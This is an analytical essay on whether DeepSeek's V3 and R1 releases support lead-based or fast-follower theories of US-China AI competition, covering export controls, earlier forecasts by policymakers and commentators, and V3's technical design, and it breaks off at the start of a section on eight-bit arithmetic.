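# DeepSeek's 2025 models as a test of rival theories of AI competition

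## Two accounts of how an AI lead works

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1, two language models that anyone could download and that were nearly as good as the best American ones. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), a survey of Chinese technology by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes DeepSeek's models as rivals to Western ones "for a fraction of the cost and energy consumption". People with opposing views of AI competition each took the releases as proof that they had been right.

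Two of those views matter most here. The lead-based account holds that whoever is ahead in AI can keep or widen the lead and turn it into lasting power, so it is worth giving up a lot to be first. The fast-follower account holds that rivals soon reproduce what the leader has achieved, and more cheaply, so leads are short and racing gains little. As stated, both accounts are so vague that almost any news would fit them, and making them more precise requires defining some terms.

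### Building a model and copying one

A developer first trains a base model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. Later training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. A reasoning model has gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3.

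Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) identify OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They cite a reported training cost of at most $100 million, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-4 was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date.

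A follower can acquire a leader's abilities without repeating all of that work. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can then run and modify this "open-weight" model. If the leader sells access but keeps the weights private, a follower can still train a weaker model on the leader's model's answers, a practice called distillation. Followers also learn from published papers and from employees who change jobs. Economists call knowledge that passes from the developer who paid for it to others who did not a spillover.

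Since October 2022, the American government has tried to slow Chinese followers with export controls that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The chip designer Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023.

### Eight claims that could turn out false

| | Lead-based account | Fast-follower account |
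|---|---|---|
| How long a lead lasts | The leader's head start holds or grows from one generation of models to the next. | The head start is a matter of months and tends to shrink, even when the leader spends far more. |
| What chip controls do | They hold followers back substantially, because compute is the main input. | They raise a follower's costs and buy little time, because better methods make up for missing chips. |
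| How easy imitation is | Much of the know-how stays inside the leading firms, so a follower must pay something near the leader's price. | Knowing that a thing works is half the battle. Papers, open weights and the leader's own outputs supply much of the rest. |
| What racing gains | A lead of months, at the right moment, converts into lasting military or economic power. | Rivals catch up before the leader can do much with the lead, and they collect a good part of the benefit. |

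A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who thinks imitation is cheap may still want to race because they think a few months could be decisive. Someone else may expect the American lead to last for decades but doubt that it will ever matter much.

These claims also differ in how easily they can be tested. If the American lead shrank over several generations of models while American firms outspent everyone else, that would be strong evidence against the lead-based account. The claims about chips are harder to test because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the export controls. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a follower keeps pace on restricted hardware or delays its plans because it lacks chips. The claim about racing may take the longest to settle because its strongest form concerns AI systems far more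 advanced than those of 2025.

### Where the ideas come from

Business economists had a version of this argument decades ago. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the research on pioneering firms and found three main advantages: pioneers gain experience and win research races, they can secure scarce assets before rivals do, and their customers face switching costs. Latecomers have advantages too. They free-ride on the pioneer's investment and enter once the technical and market uncertainty has cleared. A change in technology may also give them an opening, and the pioneer may adapt too slowly to stop them. We can't tell from this list alone who will win in a particular market. Lieberman later became "arguably the field's loudest skeptic" of first-mover advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on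 Entrepreneurs*.

In AI the scarce assets are chips and good researchers. Switching costs look weaker, since a customer can put the same question to a different model. But Pilz and colleagues point out that Google was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, where users may stay even if a rival offers an equally good chatbot.

The equivalent argument about countries goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that late industrialisers do not simply retrace the path of the early ones, because lateness changes the speed and character of their growth. International relations scholars took from him the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a latecomer can borrow technology that others paid to develop. Latecomers still needed capital to use it, and Gerschenkron thought that the more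 backward a country was, the more it depended on special institutions to raise capital for its new industries. There is an obvious parallel in AI, where one training run can cost $100 million.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, think this advantage has largely gone, at least for advanced weapons. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the British Dreadnought. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though global trade and cyber-espionage give it far better access to foreign information than Germany had. Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation beats innovation only if the imitator can acquire the necessary industrial base without great difficulty and the innovator's know-how spreads easily. Complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000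 in the 2010s, and the skill of making them work together is largely tacit, held by experienced teams rather than recorded in blueprints. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, quoted in an article in War on the Rocks, likewise say that knowledge that cannot be written down is hard to steal.

*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (The Diplomat, 2019) questions how widely the finding applies. It accepts the case for the most demanding weapons but notes that much of the military technology whose spread worries people is considerably easier to master.

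The lead-based account draws mostly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain why a lead of months should be worth a great sacrifice. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose an American race, identify a similar assumption behind the case for one: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

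*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses a toy model to show how one project could extend its lead without out-inventing the rest of the world. Each project makes discoveries at some rate and either publishes them or hoards them, and every project can use the published ones. The project with the largest private hoard is ahead of each of its rivals, even though together they discover more. If it also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the runner-up, its lead grows. In this model, a follower that publishes everything can never overtake a leader that hoards, because the leader can use the follower's discoveries too.

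Kokotajlo then estimates how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive. He thinks that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of about 1910, so a thirty-year lead in the industrial era would probably have been enough. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. He offers this as an argument by analogy, and sees at least a 30% chance that one project would gain such an advantage if progress sped up this much. The model depends on secrecy. He notes that Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, though he expects AI projects to leak less than whole economies do.

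The two accounts differ mainly on whether AI has a threshold. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nuclear weapons had one, because a country without them had nothing nearly as good, while stealth bombers did not, because rivals just had somewhat worse planes. He thinks AI is like the bombers unless a system begins to improve itself at runaway speed. The researcher Paul Christiano had taken a similar position in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

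### Software that anyone can download

Most of these theories were based on factories, ships and aircraft. Software is different because a copy costs almost nothing and works exactly as well as the original. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concluded from this that AI would not repeat the arms races over battleships and nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) expected first-mover advantages in narrow AI to be hard to maintain if commercial firms kept driving the technology.

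Software can still be hard to make. Gilli and Gilli blame software engineering for most delays in advanced weapons, and the F-35 fighter has 5.6 million lines of code. They also cite scholars who expected computing technologies to spread quickly because they "are not capital intensive". That view fits frontier models badly, even if it holds for ordinary software.

Using a model is different from being able to make the next one. An open-weight release gives users a finished model with the tacit knowledge already built in, so Gilli and Gilli's argument doesn't limit what they can do with it. Their two conditions apply in full when a follower tries to build something better, because that takes chips, engineers and experience with large training runs. If their theory is right, followers should get existing models quickly but rarely, if ever, be first to build a better one. Gerschenkron's latecomer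 would do better than that, provided somebody could finance the chips. A believer in decisive strategic advantage could accept that models spread but reply that a download doesn't help if it arrives after the leader has used its head start.

Bostrom (2017) pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if every developer has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between them are computing power and data. So the free flow of methods, which the fast-follower account relies on, strengthens the lead-based claim that controls should target chips, because a follower could copy every published idea and still fall behind for lack of hardware.

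### Lag, capability gap and cost

People arguing about DeepSeek often confuse three quantities. The lag is the number of months between when a leader's model reaches some level of capability and when a follower's model does. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' test scores on the same date. The cost ratio compares what the leader and the follower each paid to reach the same level.

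In an invented example, a test has no maximum score, the leader scored 20 at the start, and the follower always has the score the leader had six months earlier.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 6 months |
| 12 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 6 months |
| 18 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 6 months |

The gap quadruples in a year while the lag stays the same. A newspaper could use the same table to report that the follower is falling further behind, based on the gap, or that it is keeping pace, based on the lag.

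On a test with a maximum score, the gap can close however long the lag is, because a leader near 100% has little room to improve. A follower can also tune a model to public questions, so a held-out test, whose questions stay private, is better evidence.

Suppose that the leader spent $100 million to reach a score of 50 in month 12, and the follower spent $25 million to reach it in month 18. Training gets cheaper for everybody over that time. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving roughly every six months. At that rate, the leader could have rebuilt its model in month 18 for $50 million. The general fall in training costs therefore accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold difference, leaving a factor of two to be explained by the follower's ingenuity, distillation or something else.

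The same paper puts this into a simple model. A developer who invests i dollars in training compute gets performance p = f(i), where f depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much performance each operation yields. Both improve over time, so each year a given level of performance takes less money and a given budget yields more performance. Tucker and colleagues (2020) had earlier named these the access effect and the performance effect in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, which analysed training data. The access effect lets followers catch up to a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets the leader advance in the meantime, so capabilities can spread widely without changing the developers' ranking.

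That result assumes fixed budgets and equal access to new methods. Relaxing these assumptions can help either leaders or followers, so the model alone is not enough to choose between the two accounts. Leaders pull further ahead if they increase their spending faster than others or keep their discoveries secret. Followers gain when leaders publish their weights, or when a task has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Models that read handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s.

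Suppose a follower releases a model as good as the leader's of six months before, at a quarter of the price. People who believe in fast followers will have expected something like this, but so will careful believers in the lead-based account, who never claimed that rivals would stop improving. Because both sides thought such a release likely, it should not move an onlooker far towards either, even if it surprises people who had not been following the subject.

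The two accounts predict different lags over the next few releases. Lags of six, nine and then fourteen months would favour the lead-based account, while lags of six, four and then two would favour the fast-follower account. A constant six-month lag would also fit the lead-based account, since the leader would have kept its head start. The fast-follower account would be right that the lead is a matter of months but wrong that it tends to shrink. Rivals would stay within reach, but on Kokotajlo's reasoning a six-month lead becomes more valuable as progress accelerates, so the case for racing could get stronger even if the lead did not grow. Release dates can also understate the true lag, because a leader may keep a finished model to itself for months while a follower publishes at once.

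If someone had claimed that no developer could match a given model without the leader's budget, or without chips that the export controls forbid, a single release that was a genuine counterexample would refute them.

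## What each community predicted before DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Statements people made before that day are better evidence of what they expected than their later claims. Much of what they said was advice rather than forecasting. Hardly anyone gave a date or a probability, and some of the best-known statements are about chips rather than AI models. Still, most of these people made at least one claim that could be proved false.

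### The officials who restricted the chips

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the lead-based account most plainly at a technology summit on 16 September 2022. He said the United States used to apply a "sliding scale" to certain key technologies, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He thought this was no longer enough and wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced processing and memory chips.

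He was also encouraged by the sanctions on Russia, which he said had reduced it to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's abilities over time as well as deny it technology. His policy would be in doubt if Chinese firms got equally good chips anyway, or if a large lead in chips stopped producing a lead in AI. A good Chinese AI model would not by itself prove him wrong, because he was talking about chips.

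The export controls followed three weeks later, on 7 October. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explained them that month in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The United States would no longer sell China the best AI chips. That alone would have given Chinese chip designers a home market free of American competition, so the rules also cut them off from American design software and from foreign factories that might make their chips. The government also restricted sales of advanced manufacturing equipment, to stop China from making the chips itself, and sales of American components, to stop it from building that equipment.

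The rules covered only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Allen expected the government to hold these thresholds constant while chips elsewhere improved, so that "the gap in performance will grow over time". He said the United States was telling China that it could not be part of the future of AI.

If Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier for several generations of models using only permitted chips, the chip gap would not have kept China out, even if it had grown as Allen predicted. Success with smuggled chips would be weaker evidence against him, because he had warned about smuggling. He imagined Chinese cloud companies buying 10% more chips than they needed at dozens of data centres abroad and sneaking the surplus home, and he thought the agency enforcing the controls had too little money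 and staff. The two-part threshold also allowed a fast chip with slow links to other chips, such as the H800.

Allen later told The Wire China that his title had been about the future of AI, not about "crushing China immediately". That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but it means his claim takes longer to test. One strong Chinese model, trained on chips bought before the controls or through a loophole in them, would be weak evidence about a policy meant to work over many years.

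When the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, Paul Scharre, a director at the think tank CNAS, described the goal as cutting off leading-edge chips "without unduly constraining American businesses" (CNAS 2023). In an interview with the broadcaster DW, excerpted in CNAS's *AI How Far Is China Behind the West*, he predicted that denying China chips would shut it out of building the most advanced systems and that the gap "is likely to widen over time". He also gave the best reason to doubt that the policy would work, which was that anyone who can get hold of a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it. He could therefore explain China using excellent models obtained from elsewhere more easily than China training its own.

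"We're a couple years ahead of China," Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023, as quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. "No way are we going to let them catch up." She had just mentioned both AI and chip design, so it is unclear which lead she meant. If she meant AI, a Chinese model that matched the best American one within months would contradict her. In October 2024, two months before V3, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) described the frontier of AI as advancing "more rapidly than we've seen with other technologies". If so, a two-year lead was worth more in AI than in other technologies, provided that the United States had one.

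Some people in the policy world doubted that the controls were wise. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a New York Fed study from April 2024, which found that the controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms" making the technologies the controls were supposed to protect. It also cites a critical CSIS study from November 2024, two years after CSIS published Allen's article. These critics worried mostly about American companies' sales, a concern that no Chinese model could confirm or refute.

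The officials' thinking about AI also changed after they wrote the controls. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), much of the work on the controls goes back to a few people with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and to the White House science office. ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls, and senior officials then grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The idea spread in Washington that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

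### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. His example of a decisive lead was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced and defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argued that a lead of one to three years would then give as great an advantage as the coalition had. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, he thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

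He also thought the length of the lead mattered for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, while a country two months ahead would not dare to.

He believed the United States was well ahead in 2024. He thought Chinese models were "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs", and that some borrowed heavily from American open-weight releases. But he warned that if China's government took AGI seriously, China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

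The first half of that plan depended on chips being less of an obstacle than Allen had supposed. China could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, at about $17,000, performed much like an A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that China was paying two to three times as much as Nvidia's customers for the same performance. This was tolerable, since chips made up only 50–60% of the cost of a data centre and fabrication was a small part of their price. He admitted that it was an open question whether China could make enough of them.

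He thought electricity would be the real limit on the largest computing clusters, and over the previous decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States had in total. He called the export controls "incredibly prescient" but didn't think they would be enough.

The other half of the plan was to steal American algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years, better algorithms might be worth as much to American labs as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He believed the labs' security was so poor that China could take these secrets whenever it wanted, and he feared that the crucial ones would leak within 12 to 24 months. A reader of Gilli and Gilli on fighter aircraft might object that stolen plans are useless without the tacit skill to carry them out. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese engineers already knew how to manage large training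 runs, and that the rest of the recipe "could be conveyed in a one-hour call".

A strong Chinese model would therefore not automatically refute him. If spies had stolen the methods behind it, he would have been right. His argument would suffer much more if a Chinese lab came close to the frontier using its own methods and without a national mobilisation. He had assumed that Western labs would by default be well ahead in algorithms, and tighter security cannot protect an advantage that outsiders can reinvent. He would also have been wrong if American labs stayed careless about security and China still failed to catch up.

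Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more concerned with what democracies should do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would apply pressure through military superiority and offer a share in AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped democracies could turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", an "eternal 1991".

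He called this his current guess at the best approach, so it is not quite a forecast, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that withholding chips delays China noticeably, and the second is that the coalition can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. If Chinese developers kept pace despite the controls, that would be evidence against the first. The second is harder to test, because Amodei was describing AI much more powerful than anything available in 2024, and his phrase "even just a temporary one" allows for quite a short lead.

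Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejected the plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and against America's security interests. He and Amodei both took the dangers of advanced AI seriously but came to opposite conclusions about whether to race.

### "Years, not months"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned a Senate hearing that regulation might slow American companies down so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Three specialists, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), answered him a month later in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They argued that the United States had a large enough lead to regulate without being overtaken. In large language models, they wrote, "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors."

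They based this partly on conversations with Chinese researchers, who put the lag at two to three years or more. They also noted that WuDao 2.0, released in Beijing in 2021, supposedly had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 but reached that number by combining several models. Baidu launched its rival to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones. Censorship was another handicap. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

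Chinese officials were also cautious. In March 2023, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that "China must wait" before it saw results like ChatGPT's, according to The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

Toner and her co-authors compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and thought it would probably slow down if the leaders did. They agreed with the fast-follower account that Chinese labs learned by reproducing and adjusting foreign research, but they thought this took years. A Chinese model that matched a new American one within months would show that the lag had become much shorter than they said. The comparison would also be in doubt if American labs started to copy Chinese methods.

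The article described the situation in June 2023, so it could have been right then and out of date 18 months later. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of its three authors, made a bolder claim that September. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that the American lead in AI capabilities "should endure", but he didn't say for how long. A lag that shrank steadily over several generations of models would count against his claim, though a single close result might not.

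There was some evidence of a shorter lag even before DeepSeek. Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model, seemed about as good as GPT-4 a little over a year after GPT-4 came out. He relied on a public ranking based on users' votes for the answers they preferred, which may not reveal much about harder tasks. But if he was right, the lag behind GPT-4 was already closer to one year than to three.

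### Adoption, and the spread of military technology

Ding's main argument was that a country's long-run economic growth depended less on inventing a technology first than on spreading it through the economy, and that China was poor at this. Using the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, he found that China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against America's 26.9. Over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than twice the Chinese rate. He had said since at least 2019 that China's AI strength was exaggerated, first in an interview for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) and again in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. Evidence that Chinese businesses used AI as widely as American ones would refute his argument, but a new model, however good, would not. Ding also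 said that his analysis had less bearing on military power.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, agreed that putting AI to use might be decisive, but he expected China to be better at it. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1* quotes, he predicted that the winner would depend on the final bottleneck. He gave the United States the advantage if the bottleneck was better core algorithms, but wrote "advantage China" if it was implementation, such as infrastructure and policy. Testing this forecast requires first deciding which bottleneck mattered. It would look wrong if Chinese labs took the lead in basic algorithms, or if everyone had good models and American companies still put them to better use.

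Security scholars disagreed about how easily followers could imitate new technology. In 2018, Michael Horowitz predicted that pioneers in narrow AI would struggle to keep their advantage. His forecast would look mistaken if a private company stayed several years ahead of all its rivals. Gilli and Gilli argued that advanced weapons such as combat aircraft are hard to copy cheaply or quickly. If frontier models are like combat aircraft, a follower that built one cheaply and quickly would be evidence against their argument.

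But Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, so he and Aschenbrenner could both be right: today's systems could spread quickly, while superintelligence could still give its first owner a decisive advantage. Ding testified that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its units. Matching a foreign chatbot therefore doesn't immediately make a country's military better at using AI.

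### A Manhattan Project and its critics

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, searched the report for evidence of this on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The commission did cite China's wish to lead the world in AI, which Lovely traced to a 2017 government plan for a domestic AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030. To him, the plan looked like ordinary industrial policy rather than a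 secret project to build a machine that would upend the balance of power. He compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four intercontinental ones.

Similar warnings had been around for years. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars to keep up with it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

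Helberg's claim would fail if the Chinese state turned out to have no serious AGI programme. Lovely argued more cautiously that the commission had not shown that China was racing, without denying that it might be. Later discovery of such a programme would weaken his case but would not make him wrong about the report. The commission's recommendation also rested on an unstated assumption that private American companies might not stay ahead without a government crash programme. If they did stay ahead without one, the crash programme would look unnecessary.

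The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied to Lovely's article that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project" and "there is no race", in a comment that became better known in some circles than the article. Gwern was passing on what Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster, had reported after meeting scientists, investors and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. According to Gwern, Chinese scientists were rewarded for safe, incremental work and discouraged from bolder research, but they were excellent at following up once somebody had set a clear target. Gwern added that nobody would spend "a billion dollars on a single training run" without enthusiastic backing from China's top leaders, who had other worries, such as Taiwan and the ageing population.

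On this account the Chinese were relaxed because "fast-follower China can just catch up a few years later". Americans could have the glory of inventing AGI. Chinese companies would then make it cheaply and at scale, as the carmaker BYD had done with Tesla's idea, and take most of the profits. Gwern thought it highly plausible that the United States would reach AGI first, with a lead of "a year (or two at the most)", and asked what the country would do with that time. Gwern later published the question on its own in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*.

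Gwern's comment is the best-known version of the fast-follower account from before V3, but in it he expected China to follow rather slowly. His estimate of a few years was about the lag that Toner, Xiao and Ding had described while arguing that China was weak. If a Chinese lab caught up within months, that would support his view that a lead brings little advantage, but it would also show that he had underestimated the follower. He would be wrong about Chinese science if the lab caught up through an original breakthrough, and wrong about the race if Beijing had been spending heavily on AGI all along.

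Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted the comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where another user compared it with the podcast transcript. Hsu had said something different. He did find "quiet confidence" in China, but it was confidence that the country was "not going to fall way behind" in the race for AGI. He mentioned national plans to build data centres and to make the chips for them at home. He also said that many people he had met thought the American chip controls had only helped Chinese companies, by forcing the country's chip suppliers to work together.

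Hsu then clarified his position in a reply to Lovely. He wrote that government and industry were planning together "to stay at the frontier", and that China would pursue obvious breakthroughs in a coordinated way. This contradicts Gwern's picture of a country content to wait and see. Hsu's evidence came from private conversations that he couldn't describe in detail, so outsiders couldn't check it. But later events could show that his confidence was misplaced, if Chinese models fell steadily further behind or Chinese labs still depended on American chips many years later.

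The AI safety community disagreed about what counted as racing. In another forum discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one participant said export controls seemed popular among AI policy people, including many who disliked the idea of an arms race. Another replied that the controls were "a declaration of hostility" and enough to start an arms race. Someone who wanted to slow AI down could support the controls because they held China back, or oppose them because they gave China a reason to hurry.

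### The claims and what would count against them

Several of these people estimated the American lead at one to three years, though they meant different things by it and disagreed about whether it mattered. Toner, Xiao and Ding meant the lead in language models in 2023; Gwern was counting one or two years from the creation of AGI, which did not yet exist; and Raimondo may have meant chips.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | What would count against it |
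|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, quoted by the R Street Institute | 2018 | The United States wins if core algorithms are the bottleneck, and China wins if implementation is. | Chinese labs lead in basic algorithms, or American firms do better once good models are everywhere. |
| Horowitz | 2018 | First-mover advantages in narrow AI are hard to maintain if commercial firms drive it. | A private developer stays several years ahead of every rival. |
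| Sullivan | September 2022 | The United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. | China gets equally good chips anyway, or a big lead in chips no longer gives a lead in AI. |
| Allen, CSIS | October 2022 | Fixed thresholds will make the gap in chips grow and keep China out of the future of AI. | Chinese developers stay near the frontier for several generations on permitted chips. |
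| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | China is years behind in language models and depends on foreign research. | A Chinese model matches a new American one within months, or American labs adopt Chinese methods. |
| Ding | September 2023 | The American lead should endure, and China is weak at adoption. | The lag shrinks over several generations, or Chinese firms use AI as widely as American ones. |
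| Raimondo, quoted by CSIS | December 2023 | The United States is a couple of years ahead and will not let China catch up. | China catches up, or a lag of months shows that the lead was never that long. |
| Scharre, CNAS | By May 2024 | Without advanced chips China cannot build the most advanced systems, and the gap will probably widen. | China trains such systems under the controls, and the gap does not widen. |
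| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | China can match the United States by building more and stealing algorithms. | A Chinese lab gets close with its own methods and no mobilisation, or China falls behind although American security stays poor. |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Democracies can delay their rivals by withholding chips and may turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. | Chinese developers keep pace despite the controls, or a clear lead brings no lasting advantage. |
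| Helberg, quoted by Obsolete | November 2024 | China is racing towards AGI. | The Chinese state has no serious AGI programme. |
| Lovely, Obsolete | November 2024 | The commission has no good evidence that China is racing towards AGI. | The report contains such evidence after all. |
| Gwern, in Obsolete | November 2024 | China is not racing and will catch up a few years after an American breakthrough. | China catches up within months, makes the breakthrough itself, or already has a crash programme. |
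| Hsu, quoted by Larks | November 2024 | China plans to stay at the frontier and will not fall far behind. | Chinese models fall steadily further behind. |

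## DeepSeek-V3: a near-frontier model for a reported $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3's weights and described how it built the model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. In the report, DeepSeek (2024) claims performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and puts the cost of training at $5.576 million. GPT-4 had reportedly cost up to $100 million. DeepSeek saved money partly through the model's design and partly by using restricted chips more efficiently.

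### Using a small part of a large model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, uses all of its parameters (405 billion in Llama's case) to process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

The technique is called a mixture of experts. V3 has 61 layers, and in all but the first three DeepSeek replaced the largest component with 257 small networks, the "experts". One expert processes every token. The layer scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token and sends it to the top eight. A line of Python and a line of Chinese verse can therefore use different parameters, and the model can store a great deal without using all of it for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers,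 estimates that training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 405B.

The hard part is spreading the work evenly across the experts. If the layer keeps selecting the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the layer selects. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of overused experts and raised that of underused ones. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on school maths problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3, though a general knowledge score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

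### Compressing the model's memory

A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one. It avoids reprocessing them by storing two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in every layer. This store grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory.

V3 has 128 attention heads, the units that look back at earlier tokens, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. A standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 by using multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into 512 numbers and adds 64 that carry information about the token's position. The keys and values compress well because the model computes them all from the same description of the token, so they share much of the same information.

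At two bytes per number, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes of memory per token across its 61 layers, while Llama 405B needs 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes instead of 66. The compression requires more arithmetic when the model processes a long text. It mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run, so it explains more about DeepSeek's low prices than about the reported $5.6 million training cost.

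DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time, which gives the model more to learn from each passage. When V3 is in use, its prediction of the second token is right 85–90% of the time, which lets it generate text about 1.8 times as fast as it would one token at a time.

### Eight-bit arithmetic and slow links

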